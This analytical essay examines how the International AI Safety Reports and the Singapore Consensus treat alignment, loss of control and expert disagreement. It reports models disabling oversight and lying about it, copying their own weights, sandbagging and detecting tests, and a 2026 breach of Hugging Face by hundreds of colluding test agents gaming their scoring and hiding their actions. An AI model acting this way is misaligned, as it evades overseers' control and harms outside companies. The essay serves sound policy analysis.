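Fixed probabilities would be hard to give for alignment because nobody has records of how well alignment methods work on systems that don't exist. Climate scientists, by contrast, can compare their models with more than a century of temperature records. The alternative is to ask people for forecasts. Bengio and colleagues did this for capabilities in the 2026 Report, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, and added four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that range from stagnation to faster progress. Their introduction mentions no similar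 forecast of whether alignment will keep up.

The confidence scale would be easier to adopt. Bengio cites 34 sources for the statement that users can easily get past a model's safeguards with unusual prompts or simple changes to the model. That would probably justify high confidence, at least for the models of 2024. The statement that current research will fail on future systems would deserve low confidence, since the evidence is thin and experts disagree. Such labels would also let readers see at once if confidence in a finding had risen from medium to high in a year, without having to compare the adjectives in each edition.

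### Scientific care or the price of agreement?

The hedging may reflect the strength of the evidence, or a choice of wording that everyone could accept.

Readers often can't tell from the wording alone whether a cautious sentence reflects disagreement or shared uncertainty. Suppose ten scientists have to agree on a sentence about whether current research will be enough. Three expect it to succeed, three expect it to fail, and four don't know. All ten can accept "it is unclear" because it fairly describes the field, but ten scientists who were all equally unsure would write the same sentence.

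Scientific care explains much of the cautious wording in the 2025 Report. Bengio is blunt where there is a lot of evidence, as with the 34 sources on bypassing safeguards, and tentative where there is little. He cites no source for his doubt about whether anyone can specify human values, and he presents it only as a doubt. He also hedges good news, calling the results of experiments on scalable oversight "preliminary" and progress on using AI to help supervisors "modest". If the hedges were mainly meant to reassure governments or companies, one would expect fewer of them on the hopeful findings.

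The need for agreement probably shaped the Singapore Consensus more than the Safety Report, because Tegmark and colleagues revised the 2025 edition of the Consensus several times in response to participants' comments. A prediction that current research will fail would have been unlikely to remain after those revisions, even if many participants believed it.

The 2026 edition is more cautious in describing what highly capable systems might do, and its phrase "may potentially attempt" hedges the same verb twice. This change is also hard to explain by evidence alone, because Bengio and colleagues had more evidence by then of behaviour that undermines control, which would normally justify firmer wording. The change may be only stylistic, but it reads more like a compromise than a finding.

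The need for agreement limits what a reader can infer from omissions. Neither Consensus predicts failure, but that is weak evidence about how many contributors privately expect it. The need for agreement also makes the firm statements more impressive. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which all build these models, commented on the 2025 Report, and Bengio still published the sentence about overtly unsafe outputs.

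## Do the documents say that today's systems could escape human control?

Neither document says this. In every edition of the International AI Safety Report, the experts treat loss of control as a risk from future AI and judge that existing systems aren't capable enough to cause it. Alignment can still be unsolved, because developers may be unable to reliably train a system to behave as intended even when it is too weak to escape their control.

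| Document | Date | On the systems of the time |
|---|---|---|
| *Interim Report* | May 2024 | loss-of-control scenarios "remain hypothetical" |
| 2025 Report (Bengio) | January 2025 | "not capable of undermining human control" |
| 2025 Consensus (Tegmark and colleagues) | 2025 | capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control" |
| 2026 Report (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" |
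| 2026 Consensus (Casper and Mindermann) | July 2026 | capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control" |

The wording is firmest in January 2025, when Bengio writes that experts agree current capabilities are too weak to create "any meaningful risk" of active loss of control. A year later, Bengio and colleagues write that systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control.

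These five findings aren't independent. Tegmark and colleagues cite the 2025 Report and quote its claim of a "broad consensus". Casper and Mindermann repeat the 2025 Consensus almost word for word, and they link the claim to the January 2025 Report, whose evidence stops in early December 2024. They could have cited the 2026 Report, but even its evidence stops before December 2025. So "current" in a document from July 2026 describes systems that were at least seven months old.

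### Three conditions

The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems could undermine human control and whether they would do so. The 2026 report adds a third factor, the environment in which people deploy the system.

The capabilities include evading oversight, carrying out long plans and stopping people from taking countermeasures. The propensity is a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, either because somebody has told the system to or because it is misaligned. The environment has three features of its own:

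- Criticality is how important the surrounding systems are.
- Access is what the AI can reach, such as the internet or other computers.
- Permissions are what it may do, such as run code or spend money.

Suppose a florist and a cloud-computing company deploy the same AI agent. The florist's agent can read and answer customers' emails. The cloud company's agent manages servers that banks and hospitals depend on, and it is allowed to start new servers without asking anyone. Both agents have the same propensities, but only the second could do serious damage or find a computer to copy itself to.

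A system can undermine human control only if it has the capabilities, the harmful propensity and the access to do so. A capable system with no harmful propensity doesn't try. A misaligned system with weak capabilities tries and gets caught, and one with strong capabilities but no access has no opportunity to use them. Restricting a system's access can therefore work even where alignment has failed.

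But the environment is likely to become more dangerous as capabilities improve, so the conditions aren't independent. Bengio and colleagues include environments in which a system "can gain" access that nobody gave it, so a capable enough system could create part of the third condition for itself. Companies also have a commercial reason to give more capable systems more permissions, because those systems can do more useful work with them.

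### What current systems could not yet do

According to the 2026 Report, some of the capabilities had already appeared in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers set during training) to new servers.

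The 2026 Report said long-term autonomy was "not yet feasible", because agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models also couldn't reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Loss of control would require a system to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, but models that showed one of them in a laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

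Some of this evidence was already old when the report was published. Its chart of performance on self-replication tasks shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their developers had replaced with more capable models by February 2026.

It is also hard to say how far short the systems fell. Bengio and colleagues write that experts don't agree on which capabilities, or what level of them, would be enough. They don't say whether an agent would have to work alone for a day, a week or a year. So the statement that current systems lack the capabilities is an expert judgement that the gap is large, and nobody can check it against an agreed threshold.

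Even a single edition can give different impressions of how long agents could work. Bengio and colleagues mention half-hour programming tasks that agents can complete reliably. On the day of publication, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that AI could now complete some tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours". Both claims can be true if the difference is reliability, since a model can sometimes complete much longer tasks than those it completes reliably.

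### Can tests establish what a system lacks?

The judgement depends on tests, but the same paragraph of the 2026 executive summary warns that these tests may miss dangerous capabilities because models have become better at recognising and exploiting tests. In some of the sandbagging experiments, researchers had told the models that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use.

Casper and Mindermann write that capabilities and behaviour that undermine control are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They give the example of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that Claude 4.6 often mentioned that it might be in a test, and concluded that its own results couldn't provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned.

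This is consistent with their statement that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control. A model can spoil a test by behaving better than usual during it, which is much easier than preventing everyone who wants to switch it off from doing so. Casper and Mindermann describe recent experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about individual components of loss of control, and don't claim that any current system could combine them.

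Still, the claim that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control relies on test results, so it gets harder to support as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

Bengio emphasised the change more than the reassurance. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published on the day of the 2026 launch, he said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

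### How long can agents work alone?

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help, measures this by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at "at least 16 hours".

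Bengio and colleagues report that time horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Going from 320 minutes to 16 hours, or 960 minutes, takes

log₂(960 ÷ 320) ≈ 1.6 doublings.

At one doubling every seven months, that increase would take about 11 months. METR's January figures show one doubling every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate it would take less than five months. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the faster rate fits better. The seven-month average since 2019 was accurate, but it underestimated the pace in the months after the report came out.

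METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far above 16 hours the real figure is. A correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The hours measure how long a person would take to do the tasks, so they don't show that the model ran for 16 hours without help. Most of the tasks involve software, where progress has been unusually fast.

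A 50% success rate is also a long way from dependable. If an agent had to complete five such tasks in a row, with an even chance at each, it would succeed one time in 32. That would be useless to most employers. It would be less reassuring if many agents were trying, because only one has to succeed. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and an early failure might alert somebody. But low reliability protects much better against one agent than against many.

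A time horizon of 16 hours shows that Bengio and colleagues' description of agents as reliably failing on longer tasks went out of date quickly, unless "longer" now means several days of a person's work. An agent with that time horizon still might not be able to sustain the long campaign they had in mind.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents whose cyber abilities OpenAI had been testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

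The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then acted to contain them.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. That makes the breach look more like an extreme form of reward hacking than an attempt to escape human control. The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face, and it may not make much difference to the wider risk either, because an agent trying to improve its score can still break through barriers.

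In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), announced its assessment of the breach. The United Nations General Assembly established the 40-expert panel, which Bengio co-chairs. He said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system under three conditions. The system would need a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that didn't prevent it from doing so. In his view, all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

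These conditions are nearly the same as those in the 2026 Report, but the one about capability is easier to meet. The Report required capabilities that could allow a system to undermine human control. In September, Bengio referred to the capability to pursue a misaligned goal, and an agent may need far less ability to break into one company than to defeat everyone trying to stop it. He was speaking for the UN panel, so his statement doesn't revise the Report's finding.

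### Was it a loss of control?

The answer depends on how "loss of control" is defined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to the subject, presents the Report's definition alongside the one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The UN panel uses another definition.

| Source of definition | What counts as loss of control | Does the breach qualify? |
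|---|---|---|
| 2025 Report | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | No |
| 2026 Report, chapter on loss of control | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | No |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably |
| UN panel | People can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Arguably |

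The breach doesn't meet either of the Report's definitions of loss of control, because people stopped it, even though some of OpenAI's agents had spent several days doing things that nobody at the company wanted or apparently knew about. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep for three seconds has lost control of the car in the everyday sense, but not in the Report's sense if she can still wake up and brake.

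Under the other two definitions, the answer depends largely on whether failing in one respect is enough. OpenAI clearly failed to constrain its agents, but it could still stop them once it knew what they were doing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably keep agents under control today. This is a fair criticism of the word "reliably", because one successful shutdown is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

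The Report's stricter definition is useful because it limits "loss of control" to cases that people couldn't put right, rather than including every serious accident with an AI agent. But it also worsens the evidence dilemma, because by the time anyone can be sure that a case qualifies, it may be too late to do much about it.

The definition concerns recovery, not the amount of damage. Bengio points out that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. Something can therefore be very hard to recall without being especially intelligent or causing a catastrophe. Casper and Mindermann also mention existing agents that have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and report credible fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". If somebody deliberately released such an agent, it might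 get out of control without having to outwit a developer.

### Which parts of the argument are weaker now?

The breach most weakens the idea that AI models undermine human control only in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues had written that models did this in specific experimental settings, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The agents in the breach were also in a test, but they affected a real company outside it, and people caught them only after the attack was over.

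It also shows that a dangerous environment can exist before a company releases anything. The 2026 Report's third condition is mostly about where people deploy a system, such as a power grid or a bank, but OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation, behind barriers that were supposed to make the environment safe. Casper and Mindermann note that developers now use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight. A company that tests a system before deciding how much access to give it needs to know that the test itself is secure.

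Most of the evidence in the 2026 Report is about what a single model can do, although its definition of loss of control covers "one or more" systems. A test of one agent may underestimate what a group could do, because hundreds of agents that share information can make up for one another's failures.

The breach does little to weaken the argument about persistence. An agent that can break into a system can't necessarily survive every attempt to remove it, and OpenAI and Hugging Face could still cut these agents off. For the same reason, the statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control can still be defended under the Report's definition. It now depends more on people's ability to shut systems down, and less on the systems' inability to act for long or get past barriers.

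The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons from the breach. The more immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, a problem that better practice could largely fix. The second, which worries the panel more, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The breach is much stronger evidence for this alignment problem than for the claim that today's systems could permanently escape human control.

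## Which disagreements among experts do they record?

The main disagreement is about how likely people are to lose control of AI in the next several years. In the 2025 Report, Bengio writes that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. People with any of these views can still agree that alignment is unsolved.

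### How the split changed

The earliest version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was less specific. It reported no consensus among experts about how likely the most severe risks were or when they might occur. The three views first appeared in January 2025. Tegmark and colleagues repeated them in the 2025 Singapore Consensus and added that experts did not agree on the likelihood.

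The 2026 Report reduces the three views to two. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, and others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, given how severe it could be. The second group could include both someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 80%, so readers can no longer tell, as they could in 2025, whether some experts expect loss of control to happen.

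The 2026 International AI Safety Report also no longer includes the time limit used in 2025. An expert who thinks loss of control is impossible this decade but likely by 2060 would have counted as a doubter in 2025, but could be counted on the other side in 2026 even though her view hasn't changed.

The 2026 chapter gives more detail on the doubters' reasons, which don't depend on alignment having been solved. Some argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others argue that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour.

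The summary of the 2026 Consensus emphasizes agreement. Bengio and colleagues welcome a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities" across companies, countries and institutions. Experts who agree on these priorities may still disagree widely about how great the danger is.

### Why the estimates differ so much

In 2024, Bengio attributed experts' different views of severe risks to different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well that would work. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead pointed to disagreements about future capabilities, propensities and deployment. The addition of propensities brings the dispute closer to alignment, because experts evidently differ over how future systems will tend to behave, even if they agree that today's methods can't guarantee good behaviour.

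They don't have to differ about propensities to reach very different conclusions, though. In this example with invented numbers, each estimate assumes that the ones above it have come true:

| Estimate | Worried expert | Doubtful expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to undermine human control | 80% | 10% |
| Such a system has a harmful propensity | 50% | 50% |
| It gets the opportunity, and nobody stops it | 50% | 2% |
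| All three happen | 20% | 0.1% |

The two experts have the same opinion of alignment, but one thinks loss of control is 200 times as likely as the other does.

Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys on the disagreement. In one of them, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These results make it hard to dismiss either side as a fringe. But the researchers answered in 2023, and expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its effects.

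Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?* and found two broad outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might be unable to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with some basic ideas in AI safety. This unfamiliarity may partly explain why they worry less, but people who doubt a danger also have less reason to read about it.

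Different expectations about AI capabilities also lead experts to disagree on other subjects. In 2024, some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Economists disagree about jobs partly for the same reason. Some expect modest effects on the economy, while others argue that wages and employment could fall sharply if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. The disagreements about jobs and loss of control are related, because an expert who doubts that AI will ever become that capable has a reason to worry less about both.

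### The objections from Ireland

The interim report has an annex headed "Differing views", where members of the Expert Advisory Panel could record objections they still had after seeing a near-final draft. Of the 32 members, only Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, used it, leaving two notes.

In one note, he objected that the tone was too negative. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did. He feared this would weaken the text's effect on policymakers.

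His worry is reasonable, since a minister who thinks nothing will help has no reason to pay for alignment research. But Bengio had written in both the summary and the conclusion that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. The objection is to the impression the findings leave, not to whether they are true. In his note, Seoighe doesn't dispute the conclusion's discouraging statement that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced AI.

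In his other note, about coverage, he asked for future editions to examine how generative AI affects education, democracy and the way people get information, and to cover regulation alongside technical remedies. He also wanted more on assessing a system's effects on human rights before developers build and release it, and called the lack of this a significant omission. These requests are compatible with the claim that alignment is unsolved, but they suggest that a report could describe the technical problem accurately and still leave out much of what governments need to know.

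The series later moved away from part of this request, since the narrower 2026 Report largely leaves human rights and fairness to other assessments.

Neither full edition lists an annex of differing views in its table of contents, but in the 2025 Report the contributors say near the front that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. The 2026 Report has no such sentence on the equivalent page, although it includes a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. Readers can therefore learn that experts disagree, but usually not who holds which view.

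### Is perfect fairness possible?

The interim report also records a dispute that is more directly about alignment. Bengio wrote that, from society's point of view, the alignment problem is "ill-defined", because no AI system can represent everyone's values when people disagree. On this view, calling alignment unsolved is slightly misleading, because it suggests a single problem with a solution to find.

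Researchers have had a more precise version of this argument about fairness. Some mathematical results suggest that, under reasonable assumptions, no system can be fair in every sense at once. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans for two groups of 100 people. In one group 50 people would repay, and in the other 20 would. In both groups, the system approves 80% of those who would repay and mistakenly approves 20% of those who wouldn't:

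| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Wouldn't repay, but approved | 10 | 16 |
| Share of approved people who repay | 80% | 50% |

The system treats the two groups equally in one sense, because it makes mistakes at the same rates in both. But an approval is much more reliable in the first group than in the second. If the bank made approvals equally reliable, the error rates would differ. As long as the two groups would repay at different rates, only a system that made no mistakes could achieve both kinds of fairness and still be useful.

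Other researchers reply that practical solutions exist. Developers can often satisfy several definitions of fairness more fully than they do now, and some studies have found that developers can reduce unequal treatment without losing much accuracy.

Both sides can be right, because a proof that perfection is impossible doesn't show how close to it developers can get. Similarly, in alignment, a system that can't satisfy everyone might still behave reliably.

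### Russell and Hinton on losing control

Some contributors have argued opposite sides of the main dispute in their own publications. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers to both full editions of the International AI Safety Report. Sayash Kapoor, who works with Narayanan at Princeton University, was in the writing group for both.

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the field has built AI on a mistaken idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2022), he calls this idea the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. This works while machines are weak or their tasks are narrow. But he argues that any objective leaves out some things people care about, and that a more capable machine will be better at sacrificing those things.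 Progress in AI therefore makes the problem worse unless the design changes.

His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, which is the idea behind assistance games. So he doesn't think alignment is hopeless. He worries that companies are making a potentially dangerous kind of machine more powerful instead of developing a safer kind.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares people's position in relation to AI with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. The comparison shows that intelligence can bring power over others. It is weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of AI, because gorillas didn't design humans, test them or decide where they could go.

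Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, emphasises how differently people and machines learn. A teacher needs years to pass on what she knows, whereas many copies of an AI model can each learn from different data and then combine the results by sharing the changes to their internal numbers. He expects such systems to become more intelligent than people, and thinks they may seek control because control helps with almost any goal.

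In December 2024, Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. This is his personal judgement, not the result of a model. Headlines about his warnings can obscure that he thinks survival is much more likely than extinction.

Russell and Hinton also joined Bengio and others in writing *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has therefore taken a side in the dispute, though to his credit every edition still includes the doubters' view.

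### Narayanan and Kapoor on normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably transform society over decades, as electricity did. They consider AI important, and use "normal" to mean that people can shape it and stay in charge of it, and that nobody should treat it as a new species or a separate kind of mind.

Much of their argument is about speed. A new method has little effect until it becomes a useful product and organisations then change how they work, which can take far longer than the research. These steps tend to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, because people there demand more evidence before relying on a new system.

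Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. An AI system could be very good at planning and still have little effect on the world if nobody gave it money, access or authority. They expect people to keep control with methods that already work for other technology, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what a system can reach. They think more and more human work will consist of supervising AI in this way.

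"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses. In the usual story, someone gives a powerful AI system a badly chosen goal, which the system then pursues at everyone's expense. The paper replies that a system would have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone trusted it with that much power. It accepts that a system might deceive its developers, but treats this as an engineering problem for them to work on before and after release.

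They are also sceptical about making the model itself the main defence. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a persuasive email from a bank. The same text could serve an honest advertisement or a fraud, and the chatbot often lacks the information to distinguish them. Spam filters and the bank's own security checks have a better chance of stopping the fraud, because they can use information about where the email came from and what happens next. This argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment, where the model's own behaviour is the danger.

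Their reliance on earned trust has two weaknesses. A model that can detect when it is being tested could earn trust it doesn't deserve, and companies may give models power too early because their rivals are doing the same.

A further difficulty is that the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, before anyone had decided to trust the agents with important work. But the breach also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and were still able to cut the agents off.

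The 2026 Report presents the worried side more directly than the doubtful one. Its sources for the view that extinction is plausible include the paper by Bengio, Hinton and others and one that Russell co-wrote. It cites four works for the opposing view, none of them by Narayanan or Kapoor. One is a survey of scepticism about AI risk co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, who is one of the most worried researchers. Another, co-written by Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, examines popular arguments against existential risk. Both may describe the sceptics' arguments accurately, but a reader who wants the best case for doubt would do better to start with a sceptic's own work.

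The Singapore Consensus draws on a different group. Russell sat on the committees that guided both of its editions, but neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is listed as a contributor. The agreement it reports is therefore weaker evidence about what researchers who share Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook would accept.

### Where the agreement becomes thin

All four could accept the 2026 Report's sentence that researchers "cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended". Russell would expect this of machines with fixed objectives, and it supports the call for more safety research that he and Hinton signed. For Narayanan and Kapoor, unreliable models are a good reason to put the main defences elsewhere. The sentence is easier to agree on because it leaves open how dangerous the unreliability is and who should deal with it.

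The experts would agree less about how much alignment research is worth. In the earlier example, suppose the research cut the chance of a harmful propensity from 50% to 5%. The worried expert's estimate of loss of control would fall by 18 percentage points, from 20% to 2%. The doubtful expert's would fall by less than a tenth of a point, from 0.1% to 0.01%. The doubtful expert might still want the research because it would make chatbots more honest or software agents more useful, but she would have much less reason to give it priority over cybersecurity.

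People who worry about AI also disagree about how much alignment would achieve. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a member of the 2026 Report's writing group, distinguishes between a sudden takeover by a very powerful system and a slow accumulation of smaller harms that weakens society until it can't recover. Better alignment would help more directly with the takeover. Someone who mainly fears the gradual harms might agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about making institutions more resilient, despite being much more worried than they are.

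People could manage alignment for decades without solving it if it resembles computer security. Nobody knows how to write large programs that are free of security flaws, but banks still operate online by limiting what each customer and employee can do, watching for fraud and reversing payments when something goes wrong. Russell and Hinton, however, fear a failure that nobody could reverse, after which it would matter little that the defences had usually worked. So the disagreement depends largely on whether people will always have a chance to correct their mistakes, and a finding about today's training methods can't settle that.

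## Was the claim contested during drafting?

The published accounts of the drafting don't show whether reviewers contested the claim that alignment is unsolved, though they may well have. People from governments, AI companies and civil society read drafts of the Report, and conference participants read drafts of the Consensus. Both groups of writers then revised their texts. If a reviewer asked for a milder sentence and got it, the final text would not show that.

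The clearest record of dissent is the annex to the May 2024 interim report, where Ireland's two notes concern tone and coverage and don't mention alignment. This is weak evidence that everyone else agreed, since an objector could have won the argument, lost it and dropped the objection, or had no right to add a note.

### How the Report's writers handle objections

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 Report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the writers then prepared a consolidated draft. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society reviewed that draft. The writers, the chapter leads, the two lead writers and the Chair considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

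The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, which was not on the previous year's list. About 70 people also reviewed material informally, among them the economist David Autor and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research.

Suppose one of these companies had objected to the sentence that researchers "cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended", arguing that its newest model did so in nearly every conversation. The writers could have kept the sentence, added the company's figures or looked for a more exact word than "reliably". Neither the company nor a government's nominee could have blocked the sentence, because the writing team had full discretion over the content. This protects unwelcome findings from pressure. But "where appropriate" also allows the writers to reject a good objection, and readers can't find out if they did.

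The rules for the first report are more detailed about disputes. They are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published three months after the Bletchley summit. A disagreement within the panel goes through these steps:

- The panel meets at least twice during the work and comments on drafts.
- The Chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus.
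- If they fail, the Chair decides.
- Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have that view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules give only panel members the right to a printed dissent, so a writer, senior adviser or company reviewer could have disagreed strongly about alignment and had no formal way to tell readers.

The January 2025 edition followed these rules, according to the UK government (2025). It's less certain that the 2026 edition did, because the 2024 document applied its procedures to the two versions of the first report and called for a review of the rules before any later one. But the option to include dissenting views probably remained, since the government's notice about Bengio's panel still mentioned it when last updated in July 2025, while work on the second edition was under way.

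Under this procedure, the Chair can keep a disputed sentence as firm as he thinks the evidence allows, with the objection printed beside it. He also appoints the writers and senior advisers, and the 2024 rules give him the final say on the report's scope and final wording. Bengio, the Chair, has warned publicly about losing control of AI, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether he would notice a sentence that leaned too far towards his own view.

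The same rules also give some reason to doubt that worry, because they require the writers to present disagreements among experts objectively. The hedges on both hopeful and gloomy findings suggest that the writers took this seriously. Bengio also distinguishes his roles in public. In his interview with Transformer, he argued as a researcher, not as Chair, that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. This can't show how he settled any particular dispute over wording, though.

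The secretariat could also influence the text. Under the UK government's rules, it advises the Chair on whom to recruit as writers, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the report suitable for policymakers. Its staff came from the UK's AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute) and from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the 2025 edition that the UK government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. But a secretariat that summarises several hundred comments can affect which ones seem important, even without formal power over the text.

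### How the Consensus arrives at a sentence

The Singapore Consensus began as a consultation draft by a planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. All conference participants received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person. It went through several rounds of changes to produce a text that would, in the document's words, "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

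The 2026 edition updated the previous one, which an earlier conference had already discussed. A steering committee of 14 and all the participants received the new draft, and Bengio and colleagues describe the same rounds of written and spoken feedback. The larger committee included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models.

Neither edition's account of this process mentions a vote, a person who settles disagreements or a way to record dissent, and neither defines "broad". If 90 of 100 participants supported a sentence, most people would call that broad consensus, and the other 10 would have to accept the sentence or keep arguing.

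Under these conditions, a disputed claim about alignment can easily become a research topic. Suppose a draft said that nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, but one participant thought assistance games were a promising answer and another thought superhuman systems were too speculative to mention. The coordinators could satisfy both by calling instead for research on aligning more capable systems, which people can support whether they think the research is nearly finished or has barely begun.

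The organisers also had a reason to look for agreement. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page that introduces the document, gives its aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on which areas of technical safety research are important. That is a reasonable aim, since a list of shared priorities is more useful to anyone who funds research than a text full of minority opinions would be. Given that aim, it isn't surprising that the document contains few disagreements.

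Differences between the editions are the closest thing to evidence of what participants disputed. The 2026 edition, for example, drops the passage on corrigibility. Participants may have objected to it, or the coordinators may just as easily have wanted a shorter chapter about problems that had appeared in recent tests. Only the drafts and comments could show which explanation is right.

### How climate scientists do it

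The UK government said when it announced the rules for the first report that they were inspired by best practice in similar initiatives, such as those of the IPCC, the climate panel. The AI documents differ greatly from the IPCC's reports in two ways. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | IPCC |
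|---|---|---|---|
| Who comments on drafts | Government nominees, specialists, companies, civil society | Conference participants | Experts and governments |
| Who settles the wording | The writers and the Chair | The coordinators, after rounds of feedback | Government delegates, for the summary, with scientists present |
| Can one government hold up a sentence? | No | No | Yes, in the summary |
| Publication of comments | Not required by the 2024 rules | Not part of the described process | Yes, with replies |

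A famous example of governments negotiating the wording of a scientific finding comes from 1995, when delegates met in Madrid to approve a summary that attributed some climate change to people. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the finding, and the delegates debated a single adjective for a long time before agreeing that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the global climate. The word was weaker than some scientists wanted, but the governments that approved it couldn't easily claim afterwards that the finding was only the opinion of some scientists.

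No government had to agree to the wording of the International AI Safety Report's statement that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". If delegates had negotiated it word by word, they might have removed "even" or replaced "reliably" with "always". The report could therefore be more direct, but a minister who dislikes the statement can say that her government never agreed to it.

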